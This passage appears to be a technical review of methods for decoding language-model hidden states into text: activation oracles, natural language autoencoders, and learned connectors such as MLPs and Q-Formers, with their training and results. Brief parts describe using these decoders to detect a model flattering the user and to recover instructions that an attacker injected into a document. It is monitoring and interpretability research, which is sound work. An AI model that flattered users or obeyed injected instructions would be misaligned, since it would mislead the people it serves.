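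h′ = h + 2‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The earlier example now gives (3, 14) instead of (3, 9). In a real model with thousands of dimensions, h and v will often be closer to perpendicular than they are here. If they are exactly perpendicular, the sum is 45 degrees from v with the original formula and about 27 degrees from v with the doubled version. V's share of the squared length rises from 50% to 80%.

On AObench, a set of tests Bauer and colleagues built for activation oracles, the stronger injection improved overall performance only slightly. It was the last of their changes, which together raised the chance-adjusted score from 0.244 to 0.435. They still recommend choosing the injection strength carefully, because their hallucination score, on which higher is better, rose from 79% to 85%. This score averages four tests. One checks for obviously unsupported details, but another asks the oracle to predict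 a number in a sum, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that the oracle invents details less often.

Their explanation is that language models tend to weight tokens about equally and are seldom given a prompt in which one token matters so much, so a longer vector helps to offset this tendency. I find this only partly convincing. Attention reads normalised vectors, so a longer vector doesn't automatically have more influence. Doubling the added term changes the direction of the sum, so that the question mark makes up a smaller share of it, and also makes it harder for later blocks to change that direction. Either effect could produce the gain without any change in how the decoder weights its tokens.

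The questions used for training mattered more than the formula. Bauer and colleagues thought that many of the LatentQA questions asked for details a decoder couldn't reliably find in the vectors, which would reward guessing. They instead had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split the target model's written reasoning in two and write questions about the second part. Each question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its vectors. This change alone raised the AObench score from 0.244 to 0.310. Replacing web text with the target model's own writing in the context prediction task, on its own, raised the score to 0.274.

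Bauer and colleagues also found that some apparent failures of the original oracles came from how their answers were scored. The oracles based on Qwen tend to say "No" whatever the question. In one test, an oracle was 50% accurate, no better than chance, at detecting whether a model was flattering the user. The researchers then measured how much more probable "Yes" was than "No" for each example. An example with flattery had a higher value than one without it about 83% of the time. The oracle had read relevant information from the vectors, but its threshold for saying "Yes" was wrong.

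Sampling several answers and checking whether they agree helps reduce hallucination. On Taboo, answers from a single vector were right 46.6% of the time. When the researchers took ten samples and kept an answer only if at least eight agreed, 94.3% of the kept answers were right, but only 19.4% of cases had one.

### How natural language autoencoders receive a vector

Bauer and colleagues also tried replacing the placeholder's embedding with a vector of fixed length. Every run that did this on Qwen3-8B performed significantly worse than runs with their usual formula. They suggest that the residual stream changes direction sharply in the first block and only gradually afterwards, so a mid-layer vector fits in better after the second block than at the embeddings. But they didn't run a formal comparison, and the drop could also have come from the other differences between the two methods, which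 are the scale and whether the original vector is kept.

They were copying a method from natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced. Such an autoencoder consists of two language models. The *verbalizer*, which we call the decoder, receives a vector and writes a description of it. The *reconstructor* predicts the original vector from that description. A more accurate reconstruction presumably means that the description contains more information about the vector.

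The verbalizer's prompt asks for a description of the vector between two `<concept>` tags, where there is a special token. The program scales the vector to length 1, multiplies it by a constant α, and puts it in place of that token's embedding:

h′ = α · v / ‖v‖

With α = 60, the vector (0, 50) goes in as (0, 60), whatever the placeholder's own embedding was. Here are the four trained methods applied to the same toy vectors, h = (3, 4) and v = (0, 50):

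| Method | Where the vector enters | New vector at the placeholder |
|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | layer 0 | (0, 50) |
| Karvonen and colleagues, open-weight models | after the second block | (3, 9) |
| Bauer and colleagues | after the second block | (3, 14) |
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, with α = 60 | embedding layer | (0, 60) |

Replacing the placeholder's vector at the embedding layer avoids one of the problems that Karvonen and colleagues ran into. No block runs before the injection, so training cannot cause an earlier block to inflate the placeholder's vector, and the constant α fixes the vector's length anyway.

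Choosing α is difficult because the verbalizer is quite sensitive to it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted a test that didn't require a full training run for each value, so they trained the verbalizer briefly on vectors paired with the right descriptions, and again on vectors paired with descriptions of something else. In the second case, the vector is useless, and the verbalizer can learn only the general style of the descriptions. The gap between the two final losses therefore indicates how much the verbalizer gets from the vector, and they chose the α with the widest gap. These sweeps produced the rule of thumb that α should be about the 75th percentile of vector lengths. They acknowledge that a large α can shift the loss before any training, which confounds the comparison.

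### Learning to describe without answers

An untrained verbalizer produced nonsense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started with supervised training. They cut off texts at random points and took the vector at the last token of each. They then had Claude Opus 4.5 describe the features of each truncated text that a language model would need to predict what came next. The verbalizer learned to produce these descriptions from the vectors, and the reconstructor learned the reverse.

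After this stage, the reconstructor usually accounted for 30 to 40% of the variance in the vectors, where always guessing the average vector scores zero and perfect reconstruction scores 100%. Opus had seen only the text, so its descriptions were guesses about what the vector contained. The next stage doesn't need those descriptions. The verbalizer writes several of its own for each vector, the reconstructor tries to rebuild the vector from each one, and reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions like those that led to the best reconstructions. By the end, the reconstructions accounted for 60 to 80% of the variance.

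This objective does not require readable English. In early experiments without the supervised stage, some runs drifted into garbled text while the reconstructions kept improving. Starting from fluent descriptions and penalizing text that strays too far from them has so far prevented this.

This training takes a lot of compute. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors, or 576 processor-hours. Karvonen and colleagues needed 12 processor-hours for a Gemma model a third of the size. Each description is also about 500 tokens long, so generating one for every token of a long conversation is impractical.

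Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether a verbalizer is a better starting point for a question-answering oracle by fine-tuning several versions of one on the LatentQA data. All of them did better than a plain copy of Claude Opus 4.6 with the same fine-tuning, so the earlier training with vectors helped. But more reinforcement learning didn't consistently improve results, and a decoder first trained to reproduce the preceding text often did about as well with much less computation. On one test, though, when that first stage used two or three million examples, the decoder reproduced the preceding text instead of answering the question.

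*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes the newest version. Bazzani and Mossing began with a verbalizer that reads a single vector from layer 24 of Qwen3-8B and expanded its input to 29 slots. Twenty-eight hold the same token's vectors at layers 8 to 35, and the last holds a summary of the layer-24 vectors at all earlier positions. They also added a short final training phase that rewards true claims about the text and penalises false ones. The improved version did better on most of their evaluations, but not at telling whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer or at guessing a blogger's age.

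Every evaluation improved during the first 100 of 500 training steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions got worse at naming the technique behind a mathematical answer and at revealing when a book excerpt was written. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that such information may contribute too little to reconstruction for the verbalizer to keep including it.

The summary in the last slot is now a weighted combination of the vectors at earlier positions rather than a raw vector. A small attention layer sets the weights, and a trained matrix transforms the vectors before they are combined. Together they form a connector in a system that otherwise trains only language models. Adding this connector improved the results for the age of book excerpts and made little difference elsewhere.

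## Learned connectors: linear maps, MLPs and attention-based maps

The decoders in the last section learned to read raw vectors. A connector instead learns to turn the vector into soft tokens. Researchers often train the decoder too, but don't always have to.

### Connectors for images

The idea of a learned connector comes from image-captioning models, in which a language model receives vectors from an image encoder that it was not trained on. Hidden states pose much the same problem. In 2022, Merullo and colleagues froze an image encoder and a language model and trained only a linear map between them, a set-up known as LiMBeR. The language model could then write captions, so a linear map was enough to carry a good part of an image's content into a model trained only on text.

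LLaVA, by Liu and colleagues (2023), also used a single matrix as its connector, and the next version replaced it with a two-layer MLP. Liu and colleagues first trained the connector alone on captioned images, then trained it together with the language model on questions and instructions about images.

BLIP-2 (Li et al., 2023) uses an attention-based connector called the *Q-Former*. It has 32 trained vectors, called queries, each of which attends to the image encoder's output, which may contain hundreds of vectors. The language model receives 32 soft tokens regardless of how many vectors the encoder produces.

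The training loss for LiMBeR and LLaVA depends only on the output text. Li and colleagues also trained their Q-Former to match pictures with captions before connecting it to a language model. Training does not force the soft tokens to resemble the embeddings of real words in any of these three systems, or in most connectors for hidden states.

### An MLP with a skip path

Zhao, He and colleagues (2025), in *Rep2Text*, modelled their connector on LLaVA's. They wanted to know how much of a text they could recover from the hidden state of its last token alone. One vector has to produce a whole passage, so the connector spreads it over k soft tokens:

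- u = W₂ · GELU(W₁ · LN(h) + b₁) + b₂
- cut u into k pieces u₁, …, uₖ, each as wide as the decoder's embeddings
- xᵢ = LN(Wₛh + gᵢuᵢ)

LN is layer normalisation, which gives a vector's entries a mean of zero and a variance of one. GELU is a function that pushes negative numbers towards zero. Without it, the two matrices could be replaced by a single matrix. The term Wₛh is the *skip path*, which bypasses the MLP. If the two models have the same width, Wₛ is the identity, so every soft token starts out as a copy of the hidden state and the MLP adds a different correction to each. The trained number gᵢ scales that correction.

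Take h = (4, 2) and two soft tokens, with corrections (1, −1) and (−2, 2) and gates 0.5 and 1. Before the final normalisation, the soft tokens are

(4, 2) + 0.5 · (1, −1) = (4.5, 1.5)

(4, 2) + 1 · (−2, 2) = (2, 4)

The final normalisation removes the original length of these sums, and its learned weights can set a new one during training. This avoids the manual search for a good scale that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did.

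The soft tokens go in front of an ordinary prompt, and the decoder has to write out the original text. Zhao and colleagues trained the connector on 640,000 Wikipedia passages, mostly of 16 tokens, with the decoder frozen. Training took seven hours on two A100 GPUs for decoders of up to 14 billion parameters.

With Llama-3.1-8B as both target and decoder, the output had a ROUGE-1 score of 0.48. ROUGE-1 measures the overlap in single words on a scale from 0 to 1, so the decoder recovered about half of the words. When decoders make errors, they often keep the form of the text but change the names. For the start of a Wikipedia page listing people called Rob James, one decoder produced the start of a similar page for Mark Jones, which also included an entry for a singer.

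The width of the MLP's hidden layer hardly mattered. Zhao and colleagues varied it from half to eight times the width of the hidden state. Word recovery improved slightly and the scores for meaning stayed nearly the same, so they kept the narrowest version.

### Attention over a single vector

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* tests both an MLP and a Q-Former. The MLP, which has no skip path, normalises the hidden state, passes it through a wide layer and sometimes a narrower *bottleneck* layer, and produces all the soft tokens with a single final matrix.

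That last matrix contains nearly all of the connector's parameters. The main decoder, Qwen3-4B, has embeddings of width 2,560, so 64 soft tokens contain 163,840 numbers. The reported parameter counts imply a wide layer of 5,120, so the matrix has 5,120 × 163,840, or about 839 million, of the connector's 860 million parameters. Each additional soft token would add about 13 million.

A Q-Former avoids this cost, but it needs a change before it can read a hidden state. Attention weights always add up to 1. If there is only one vector to attend to, every query gives it a weight of 1, whatever the vector contains, and all the queries receive the same information. The connector therefore makes several vectors out of one:

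- C = LN(reshape(W_c h + b_c)), which gives 8 *context slots* of the decoder's width
- Q̃ = Q + Attention(LN(Q), LN(C))
- Q′ = Q̃ + MLP(LN(Q̃))

Q starts as 64 trained queries, which are the same for every input. The second and third steps form a block. After two blocks and a final normalisation, the 64 outputs are the soft tokens.

If there were only two context slots and a query's scores for them were 2 and 0, the softmax would turn these into weights of 0.88 and 0.12, so the query's output would come mostly from the first slot. A query with the scores reversed would draw mostly on the second. The connector computes every slot from the hidden state, so the slots can't contain anything that wasn't in it, but they hold different parts or views of it, which each query can weight differently.

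With this design, each additional soft token needs only one more query of 2,560 numbers. The matrix that makes the context slots has about 84 million parameters and each block has about 79 million, for a total of 241 million.

The training follows LLaVA's two stages. In stage 1, the decoder is frozen and only the connector learns. The program writes the 64 soft tokens over the embeddings of 64 placeholders, adds the prompt "What does this representation encode?", and trains the connector to make the decoder reproduce the source text. For a text with tokens t₀ to tᵢ and soft tokens z, the loss is

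L = −(1 / (i + 1)) · Σⱼ log p(tⱼ | z, t₀, …, tⱼ₋₁)

This is the average negative log of the probability the decoder assigns to each correct token, given the soft tokens and the correct tokens before it. The stage 1 data consist of about 469,000 texts of at most 64 tokens each.

In stage 2, the connector is trained further, together with rank-64 LoRA weights in the decoder. The targets are answers to about 951,000 questions that another language model wrote about the texts. The questions don't name their subject, so that the decoder can't answer from its own knowledge alone. For a sentence about a village in Normandy, for example, one question is which country "this place" is in.

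Skipping stage 1, the reconstruction stage, lowered every score. The drop was larger when training used the full set of questions than when it used about half of them, so more question training did not make up for the missing stage.

### What the design study shows

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* compares several sizes of both connectors by the decoder's loss on held-out questions, where lower is better. "M" stands for million parameters.

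| Connector | Connector size | LoRA size | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, bottleneck of 1,024 | 195M | 132.1M | 1.6798 |
| MLP, bottleneck of 2,048 | 367M | 132.1M | 1.6818 |
| MLP, bottleneck of 3,072 | 540M | 132.1M | 1.6880 |
| MLP, no bottleneck | 860M | 132.1M | 1.6738 |
| Q-Former, 1 block, 8 context slots | 162.8M | 33.0M | 1.6818 |
| Q-Former, 4 blocks, 8 context slots | 398.8M | 33.0M | 1.6863 |
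| Q-Former, 4 blocks, 16 context slots | 482.7M | 33.0M | 1.6755 |
| Q-Former, 2 blocks, 8 context slots | 241.4M | 132.1M | 1.6388 |

The paper suggests that the MLP did best without a bottleneck because a bottleneck discards useful information. If so, the narrowest bottleneck should have done worst, but it did slightly better than the two wider ones. A difference in training could explain the result instead. In stage 2, one MLP variant had learning rates five times as high as most of the others, and its label suggests it was the one without a bottleneck.

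The cleanest comparison among the Q-Formers is between the two with four blocks, whose listed settings differ only in the number of context slots. Increasing the slots from 8 to 16 lowered the loss by about 0.011. With 8 slots, using four blocks instead of one raised the loss slightly. Having more views of the vector seems to help a little, but processing them through more blocks doesn't.

The last row has by far the lowest loss, but its Q-Former also has a different number of blocks from the others, four times as many LoRA parameters and different learning rates. The paper concludes that tuning the decoder matters more than enlarging the connector once the two are aligned. This may be true, but a fair test would change only the LoRA size.

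The comparison between the best Q-Former and the best MLP is somewhat fairer, because both have 132.1 million LoRA parameters. The Q-Former's loss is 0.035 lower, and its connector is less than a third the size of the MLP's. The geometric mean probability of the correct next token is about 19.4% with the Q-Former, compared with 18.8% with the MLP. However, the learning rates still differ, and the researchers advise caution in comparing the two families. They also report two sets of figures for word overlap with the correct answers. The MLP is ahead in one, at 0.296 against 0.284, and the Q-Former is ahead in the other, at 0.321 against 0.308.

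These gaps are probably not due to chance, since five repeats of stage 2 with different random seeds, on about half the questions, had losses with a standard deviation of only 0.0012. But the gaps are small compared with the effect of changing the decoder. Replacing a 0.6-billion-parameter decoder with a 4-billion-parameter one lowered the loss by 0.28, eight times the gap between the best MLP and the best Q-Former. The better argument for the Q-Former is that it needs fewer parameters, since the evidence that it also gives better answers is weak.

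### Should the decoder stay frozen?

Zhao and colleagues tested this for text reconstruction. After training the connector with a frozen decoder, they continued training it together with LoRA weights in the decoder. ROUGE-1 rose by 0.03, ROUGE-2 (shared word pairs) by 0.05, and ROUGE-L (the longest shared word sequence) by 0.04. The scores for meaning rose by similarly small amounts. They concluded that the connector accounts for most of the performance and kept the decoder frozen in their other experiments.

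Even these gains may overstate the benefit of tuning the decoder. The tuned version was trained on 960,000 passages beyond the original 640,000, and its connector kept training on them too. In a separate test with the decoder frozen, doubling the data from 320,000 passages to 640,000 raised another measure of word overlap from 0.477 to 0.505. Returns were diminishing by then, but the additional data could plausibly account for a good part of the 0.03 to 0.05 gain. Training the connector on all 1.6 million passages with the decoder frozen would have separated the effect of tuning from the effect of more data.

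*Universal Activation Verbalizer* places much more importance on tuning the decoder. With the stage 1 connector and an untuned decoder, answers were only modestly better than those of a decoder that received no vector. The reverse test kept the tuned LoRA weights but removed the connector's output. This decoder did much better on classification-style questions, such as those about tone, but remained weak at retrieving facts and summarising. It had learned what a good answer looks like and could often guess one, but it had no access to the particular text. Only the complete system, with both the connector and the tuned weights, did well on facts.

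The results probably disagree because the tasks are different. A language model can already write Wikipedia prose, so for reconstruction the connector only has to steer it towards the right passage, always with the same instruction. Answering varied questions is harder for a frozen decoder. Stage 1 pairs the soft tokens with a single prompt, so they only have to trigger the right text after that prompt. Nothing in the training ensures that the decoder can use them as it would use the text itself when the prompt is different.

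Another experiment in the same paper fits this explanation. The researchers first ran stage 2 without any fact questions. The system then scored 0.143 on fact questions by BERTScore, which compares meanings using another model's embeddings, although stage 1 had taught it to reconstruct texts full of facts. Further training on fact questions raised this score to 0.366, but the score on the original questions fell from 0.314 to 0.195. Training on both kinds together gave 0.361 on fact questions and 0.314 on the original ones. The ability to answer a type of question evidently depends on practice with that type, and later training on another type can weaken it.

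However, stage 2 always trains the connector along with the LoRA weights, so these results don't show that the decoder itself has to change. The missing test is to train a connector on questions while keeping the decoder frozen. Pepper and colleagues came close to this when they trained maps for SAE features, and their results show that a frozen decoder can do more than reconstruct text.

A frozen decoder may also work better on unfamiliar text. Zhao and colleagues compared their system with Vec2Text, an older method that they adapted to hidden states. Vec2Text trains a small language model, T5-base, to write the text and a second one to correct it. On Wikipedia passages from a Mistral model, the two methods had similar ROUGE-1 scores, 0.41 for the connector and 0.38 for Vec2Text. On one-sentence summaries of patients' notes, which neither had seen in training, the connector scored 0.37 and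 Vec2Text 0.14. In one case, the summary described a patient with heavy periods and fatigue, and Vec2Text wrote about someone born in New York City.

The frozen decoder in this test was Qwen-2.5-14B, which is far larger than T5-base. Zhao and colleagues argue that size does not explain the result, because a 3-billion-parameter Llama decoder did at least as well as Qwen on Wikipedia. But the Llama decoder is still more than ten times the size of T5-base, and it was not used in the clinical test. Qwen probably also learned more about medicine in its original training.

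### Training beyond the next token

All these losses compare the output with a reference text one token at a time. They can penalise a missing comma as much as a wrong name, and they penalise correct answers that are worded differently from the reference. Two systems from 2026 add a second kind of training that scores complete outputs.

In *PRISM*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) wanted to list all the instructions a model was working under, including any that an attacker had slipped into a document. Their connector is the simplest of the group. It takes the layer-16 vectors of the last 128 tokens in the target model's response and multiplies each by the same matrix to produce exactly one soft token. The matrix is about a fourteenth the size of the Q-Former described above.

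The program then rescales each result to the length of an ordinary token embedding. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, by contrast, inserted raw vectors that were far longer than an embedding. A trained matrix can rotate the vector into a direction that the early blocks handle better, which may make the extra length unnecessary.

The decoder is the target model itself, Qwen3.5-9B, with rank-32 LoRA weights. It receives no question and always writes a bulleted list. Gressel and colleagues first trained the matrix and the LoRA weights together on about 280,000 examples. They found that the lists read well but could omit minor instructions, merge separate ones or invent plausible ones.

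They then used reinforcement learning. For each example, the decoder writes six lists, and another language model judges which true instructions each list covers and which of its bullets have no support. The reward is

r = coverage − 0.4 · hallucination − length penalty

where coverage is the share of true instructions that appear in the list, and hallucination is the share of bullets without support. Suppose the prompt had five instructions, and the list has four bullets, three of them right and one invented. Coverage is 3/5 and hallucination is 1/4, so the reward is 0.6 − 0.4 · 0.25 = 0.5. The length penalty applies only to lists with fewer than half or more than one and a half times the true number of instructions. Training makes lists more likely if they score above the average of their group of six.

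Across four kinds of test prompts, this raised average coverage from 0.691 to 0.767 and lowered hallucination from 0.037 to 0.020. The improvement was largest for prompts with an injected instruction, where coverage rose from 0.531 to 0.685. These prompts were absent from the training data.

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* applies a similar idea to text reconstruction. It adopts the Q-Former with 8 context slots and 64 queries, but trains the connector and the decoder's LoRA weights together throughout. The decoder reconstructs the source text as well as it can without receiving a question, and a separate language model answers questions from the reconstruction alone. This is text inversion by design, and it lets a person read the reconstruction and see where an error arose.

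After ordinary training, the system samples eight reconstructions of each text and scores them. The score gives a weight of 0.35 to whether the reconstruction supports a correct answer about the gist, 0.35 to whether it supports one about a detail, and 0.30 to its overlap with the source in names and numbers. From these, the researchers form pairs of a better reconstruction z⁺ and a worse one z⁻, and train with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO):

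L = −log σ(β [log π(z⁺)/π₀(z⁺) − log π(z⁻)/π₀(z⁻)])

Here π is the probability the current system assigns to a reconstruction, π₀ is the probability a frozen earlier copy assigns to it, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is 0.1. The loss falls when the better reconstruction gains probability relative to the worse one.

With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the target and Qwen3-4B as the decoder, the average score for gist and detail questions was 0.389 before DPO, 0.472 after one round and 0.624 after four. The contrast within the preference pairs seems essential. In a smaller experiment, training only on the better reconstructions raised the gist score from 0.254 to 0.257, while one round of DPO with the same reward raised it to 0.334.

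But the same model, Qwen3-32B, provided both the rewards and the test scores, so some of the gain may be specific to that model's scoring. The share of reconstructions consisting largely of repeated phrases also rose, from 1.5% before DPO to 36.6% after four rounds.

DPO had mixed results on unfamiliar texts, where a different judge or fixed rules scored the outputs. In these tests, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct served as its own decoder. For harmful requests, DPO raised the score for recovering the user's intent from 0.64 to 0.77. For summaries of patients' notes, it raised the score for the main complaint from 0.38 to 0.51, but the share of patients whose sex was identified correctly fell from 96% to 70%, the same as for a model that received no text. The rewards rarely depended on such attributes, which is apparently why DPO improved recovery of the general meaning but made these details less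 accurate.

Neither paper tests whether a different connector would have changed these results. Still, the gains from a better training objective look larger than any gain from changing the connector's shape in the design study, although the papers use different measures.

### Reaching the decoder by another route

A soft token enters once, at the bottom of the decoder, and has to pass through every block. Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024), in *InversionView*, instead gave each of the decoder's attention layers its own version of the vector. The hidden state passes through six MLP layers, and then a separate matrix and bias for each decoder layer ℓ produce

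ẑ_ℓ = LN(A_ℓ z + a_ℓ)

where z is the output of the MLP layers. In layer ℓ, every token can attend to ẑ_ℓ as if it were one more token in the prompt. The early blocks can't distort the version that a later layer receives, so the question of how long a vector must be to survive them doesn't arise. The drawbacks are that the decoder's attention code has to change and that a deep decoder needs many maps. Huang and colleagues mostly used two-layer decoders that they trained from scratch, but they also attached the system to the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium. They tried putting the vector in separate attention layers too, and found no significant difference.

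This decoder can show which inputs a model treats as the same. It generates many inputs from one vector, and the program then runs each of them through the original model and keeps those that produce nearly the same vector. The vector encodes what these inputs have in common. In one experiment, a small model had to count how often a given letter occurred in a string. Late in its computation, strings with the same count but different letters produced nearly the same vector, so the model had kept the count and mostly dropped the letter. The other systems that reconstruct text could use the same check, since their output can also be fed back into the target model.

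Huang and colleagues also attach a trained vector to the hidden state to mark where in the model it came from, so one connector can work for many locations. In the other systems, each connector works for only one layer, so comparing layers requires training a separate connector for each.

Comparisons between layers have not produced a general rule about which one to read. Gressel and colleagues trained a connector and LoRA weights for each of nine layers of Qwen3.5-9B. Average coverage was 0.133 at layer 2, peaked at 0.654 at layer 16, and fell to 0.487 at layer 31. Zhao and colleagues recovered the most words from layers 10 and 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, with a ROUGE-1 score of 0.48, compared with 0.40 at layer 30. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* reconstructs text from the instruction-tuned version of the same model, and its scores generally rose with depth and were highest at layer 31.

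The two reconstruction results may be compatible. ROUGE-1 measures overlap in exact words, while the later paper scores whether the text supports correct answers. In Zhao and colleagues' results, the score for preserving the topic barely changed between layers 10 and 30. But the later paper also used longer texts and a tuned decoder, so the choice of measure may not fully explain the difference. The target model also matters, as Gemma-7B gave its best reconstructions at layer 26 of 28.

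As Gressel and colleagues describe it, *Predictive Concept Decoders*, by Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), puts a sparse concept bottleneck between the hidden state and the decoder. An encoder scores the hidden state on a large set of learned concepts, only a few of which can be active at once, and the decoder works only from the active ones. A person can inspect this short list before the decoder writes anything, but can't interpret the thousands of numbers in a soft token. However, any information the active concepts leave out doesn't reach the decoder.

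## How small a connector can be

The connectors in *Universal Activation Verbalizer* have hundreds of millions of parameters, but Pepper and colleagues got accurate descriptions from a connector with only 4,097. Its output replaces a placeholder's embedding in a prompt about the placeholder's meaning, and a frozen model, usually Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, completes the answer.

### From no parameters to 16.8 million

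Training the map requires vectors with known descriptions. Pepper and colleagues used SAE features and topic vectors. Each SAE feature has a label that another language model wrote after reading texts that activate the feature. To make the topic vectors, they gave the model a prompt such as "Tell me about bananas" for each of about 50,000 Wikipedia topics, took the layer-19 vector at the end, and subtracted the average over all topics. The result should be specific to bananas. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about 17 descriptions of each topic.

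The program scales every vector to length 1, so the map has to set the length. Training then adjusts the map to make the right description more probable. Between the scale with a bias, αh + b, and the full matrix, Wh + b, the researchers also tried two kinds of map with a low-rank term:

- scale, bias and low-rank term: f(h) = αh + UVᵀh + b
- low-rank term and bias: f(h) = UVᵀh + b

The low-rank term is built like a LoRA correction. Vᵀ reduces the vector to r numbers, where r is the rank, and U expands them back to full width.

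The table shows how the maps did on SAE features from layer 19. The last column converts the loss into the average (geometric mean) probability that the model gave each correct token of a label it had not seen in training.

| Map | Parameters | Validation loss | Probability per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 0 | 4.834 | 0.8% |
| Scale | 1 | 4.543 | 1.1% |
| Scale and bias | 4,097 | 1.787 | 16.7% |
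| Scale, bias and rank 4 | 37,000 | 1.694 | 18.4% |
| Scale, bias and rank 64 | 528,000 | 1.619 | 19.8% |
| Scale, bias and rank 256 | 2.1 million | 1.622 | 19.8% |
| Rank 4 and bias, no scaled copy | 37,000 | 2.002 | 13.5% |
| Rank 64 and bias, no scaled copy | 528,000 | 1.646 | 19.3% |
| Full matrix and bias | 16.8 million | 1.743 | 17.5% |

The form of the map matters more than its size. A scale and a bias do better than a rank-4 map with nine times as many parameters, because the scaled copy αh keeps every direction of the vector. The rank-4 map reduces the vector to four numbers, so any two features with the same four numbers produce the same soft token. At rank 64, a map without the scaled copy performs nearly as well.

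### What the bias contributes

Adding the bias lowers the loss from 4.543 to 1.787, which is about 85% of the improvement from the identity map to the best map.

The bias is the same for every vector, so it carries no information about any particular vector, but it can steer the style of the decoder's output. An untrained model asked for the meaning of an odd token tends to produce a dictionary definition, while the labels have a style of their own, such as "references to" something. Because the loss counts every token of the label, a model that starts in the wrong style scores badly even if it has correctly identified what the vector represents.

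For this reason, the 85% probably overstates how much the bias improves the descriptions. On the same SAE features, the hit rate (the share of texts, written to fit a description, that activate the feature) rose from 30.1% without training to 46.1% with a scale and a bias. This is a clear improvement, but much smaller than the fall in loss. The comparison of maps also doesn't include a trained bias with no vector, which would have shown how much of the fall in loss comes from style alone.

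Pepper and colleagues tested the bias by itself by using the zero vector as input, which removes αh and leaves only b. With a bias trained on SAE labels, the model wrote "references to specific locations and their characteristics". With a bias trained on topics, the same model described the Russian composer of *Eugene Onegin*, and further samples also leaned towards Russian culture. Qwen-2.5-14B with a topic bias produced text about the 1976 Ebola outbreak in Zaire. So this decoder can name a particular composer or epidemic even when its input is zero.

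To separate style from content, the researchers put all the SAE labels in capital letters and trained a new scale and bias on them. They then varied the vector's length before applying the map.

| Length of input vector | Descriptions in capitals | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100.0% | 12.6% |
| 0.8 | 99.9% | 28.3% |
| 1.3 | 99.4% | 40.7% |
| 2.1 | 80.1% | 42.8% |
| 3.4 | 16.8% | 38.5% |
| 5.5 | 1.4% | 24.6% |

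The length changes the soft token's direction. Let α be 1, the bias (0, 2), and the feature's direction (1, 0). At length 0.5, the soft token is (0.5, 2), which points 14 degrees away from the bias. At length 5.5, it is (5.5, 2), which points 70 degrees away.

For the event-handling feature described earlier, the shortest input vector produced a generic line in capitals about the assistant explaining a new concept. Lengths of 1.3 and 2.1 produced "EVENT HANDLING AND CALLBACKS IN PROGRAMMING". At 5.5, the model wrote about a preposition and no longer used capitals. The descriptions are best at lengths where both the bias and the vector have some influence.

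The capitals lowered the hit rate only slightly. When the researchers chose the best of six lengths for each feature, the rate was 60.7%, compared with 61.8% for a map trained on ordinary labels. This supports their view that the bias supplies the format and a generic expectation, and the vector supplies the specifics.

The length also affects how specific a description is. One feature in the 70-billion-parameter Llama produced the description "Technical code documentation and explanatory text" at length 0.5 and a description of a particular kind of variable in the build tool CMake at 2.1. The broad description worked better for recognising texts that activate the feature, and the narrow one for writing them. Pepper and colleagues picked this example from the features on which the two tests disagreed most, so the contrast will usually be weaker.

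### When a full matrix is worth having

On SAE features, the full matrix memorised its training labels, reaching a loss of 0.64 on them but 1.743 on new ones. Stopping early would not have made it better than the rank-64 map, because its loss was already higher after one pass through the data (1.691 against 1.661).

A full matrix can send 4,096 linearly independent vectors to any 4,096 places, which makes it something like a lookup table. A scale and a bias can't do this, since

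f(h₁) − f(h₂) = α(h₁ − h₂)

for any two vectors. The map can't correct the description of one feature without moving all the others by the same amount. Pepper and colleagues give this as the reason that the simple map is hard to overfit.

The ranking reverses on topic vectors. The full matrix had the lowest loss, at 1.160, compared with 1.205 for the rank-64 map and 1.366 for a scale and a bias. Pepper and colleagues attribute this to the topic vectors' lower dimensionality. Over 90% of their variance lies in about 200 dimensions, whereas SAE features spread over nearly all 4,096. A matrix whose inputs lie in 200 dimensions effectively has about 819,000 parameters (200 × 4,096). New topics also fall mostly within those dimensions, so what the matrix has learned applies to them.

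Another possible explanation was the number of labels, since each topic had about 17 and each SAE feature only one. But when the researchers trained a full matrix on topics with one label each, the validation loss kept falling. When they gave each SAE feature six labels, the matrix still overfitted about a third of the way through the first pass. These results largely rule out the number of labels, but label quality could still matter, because SAE labels are often vague or wrong and a large map can memorise mistakes. Restricting the SAE features to 200 dimensions would be a more direct test.

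How much the extra parameters help also depends on the model. To score topic descriptions, Pepper and colleagues used each one as a search query over all the topics and counted how often the right topic came first. These figures take the best of six lengths for each topic:

| Model | Scale and bias | With rank 64 added | Full matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.4% | – | 93.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 46.9% | 74.1% | 81.3% |
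| Qwen-2.5-7B | 8.3% | 51.3% | 52.6% |

Choosing the best of six requires knowing the right answer. With a single fixed length, the full matrix scored 82.9% on Llama.

According to the paper's abstract, a scale and a bias suffice. That is reasonable for Llama but not for Qwen, where a rank-64 term with under half a million parameters recovers nearly all of what the full matrix adds. I would therefore start with the rank-64 map on an unfamiliar model, rather than the smallest map.

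A better decoder can also help when the connector stays the same size. The 14-billion and 32-billion versions of Qwen-2.5 have hidden states of the same width, so a full matrix has the same number of parameters for both. Averaged over the middle half of the layers, Pepper and colleagues found the right topic among the top 100 search results 77.2% of the time for the smaller model and 81.4% for the larger. But at each model's best layer, the smaller model ranked the right topic first more often.

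### Using a map on vectors it was not trained on

A connector is much more useful if it also works on kinds of vectors that nobody has labelled. Pepper and colleagues tested each map on three collections from the same Llama model or its base version: SAE features from Llama Scope, SAE features from the company Goodfire, and the Wikipedia topics.

| Trained on | Map | Llama Scope hit rate | Goodfire hit rate | Right topic first |
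|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope | scale and bias | 46.1% | 52.1% | 8.7% |
| Llama Scope | with low-rank term | 44.6% | 42.1% | 0.8% |
| Goodfire | scale and bias | 47.6% | 59.2% | 8.4% |
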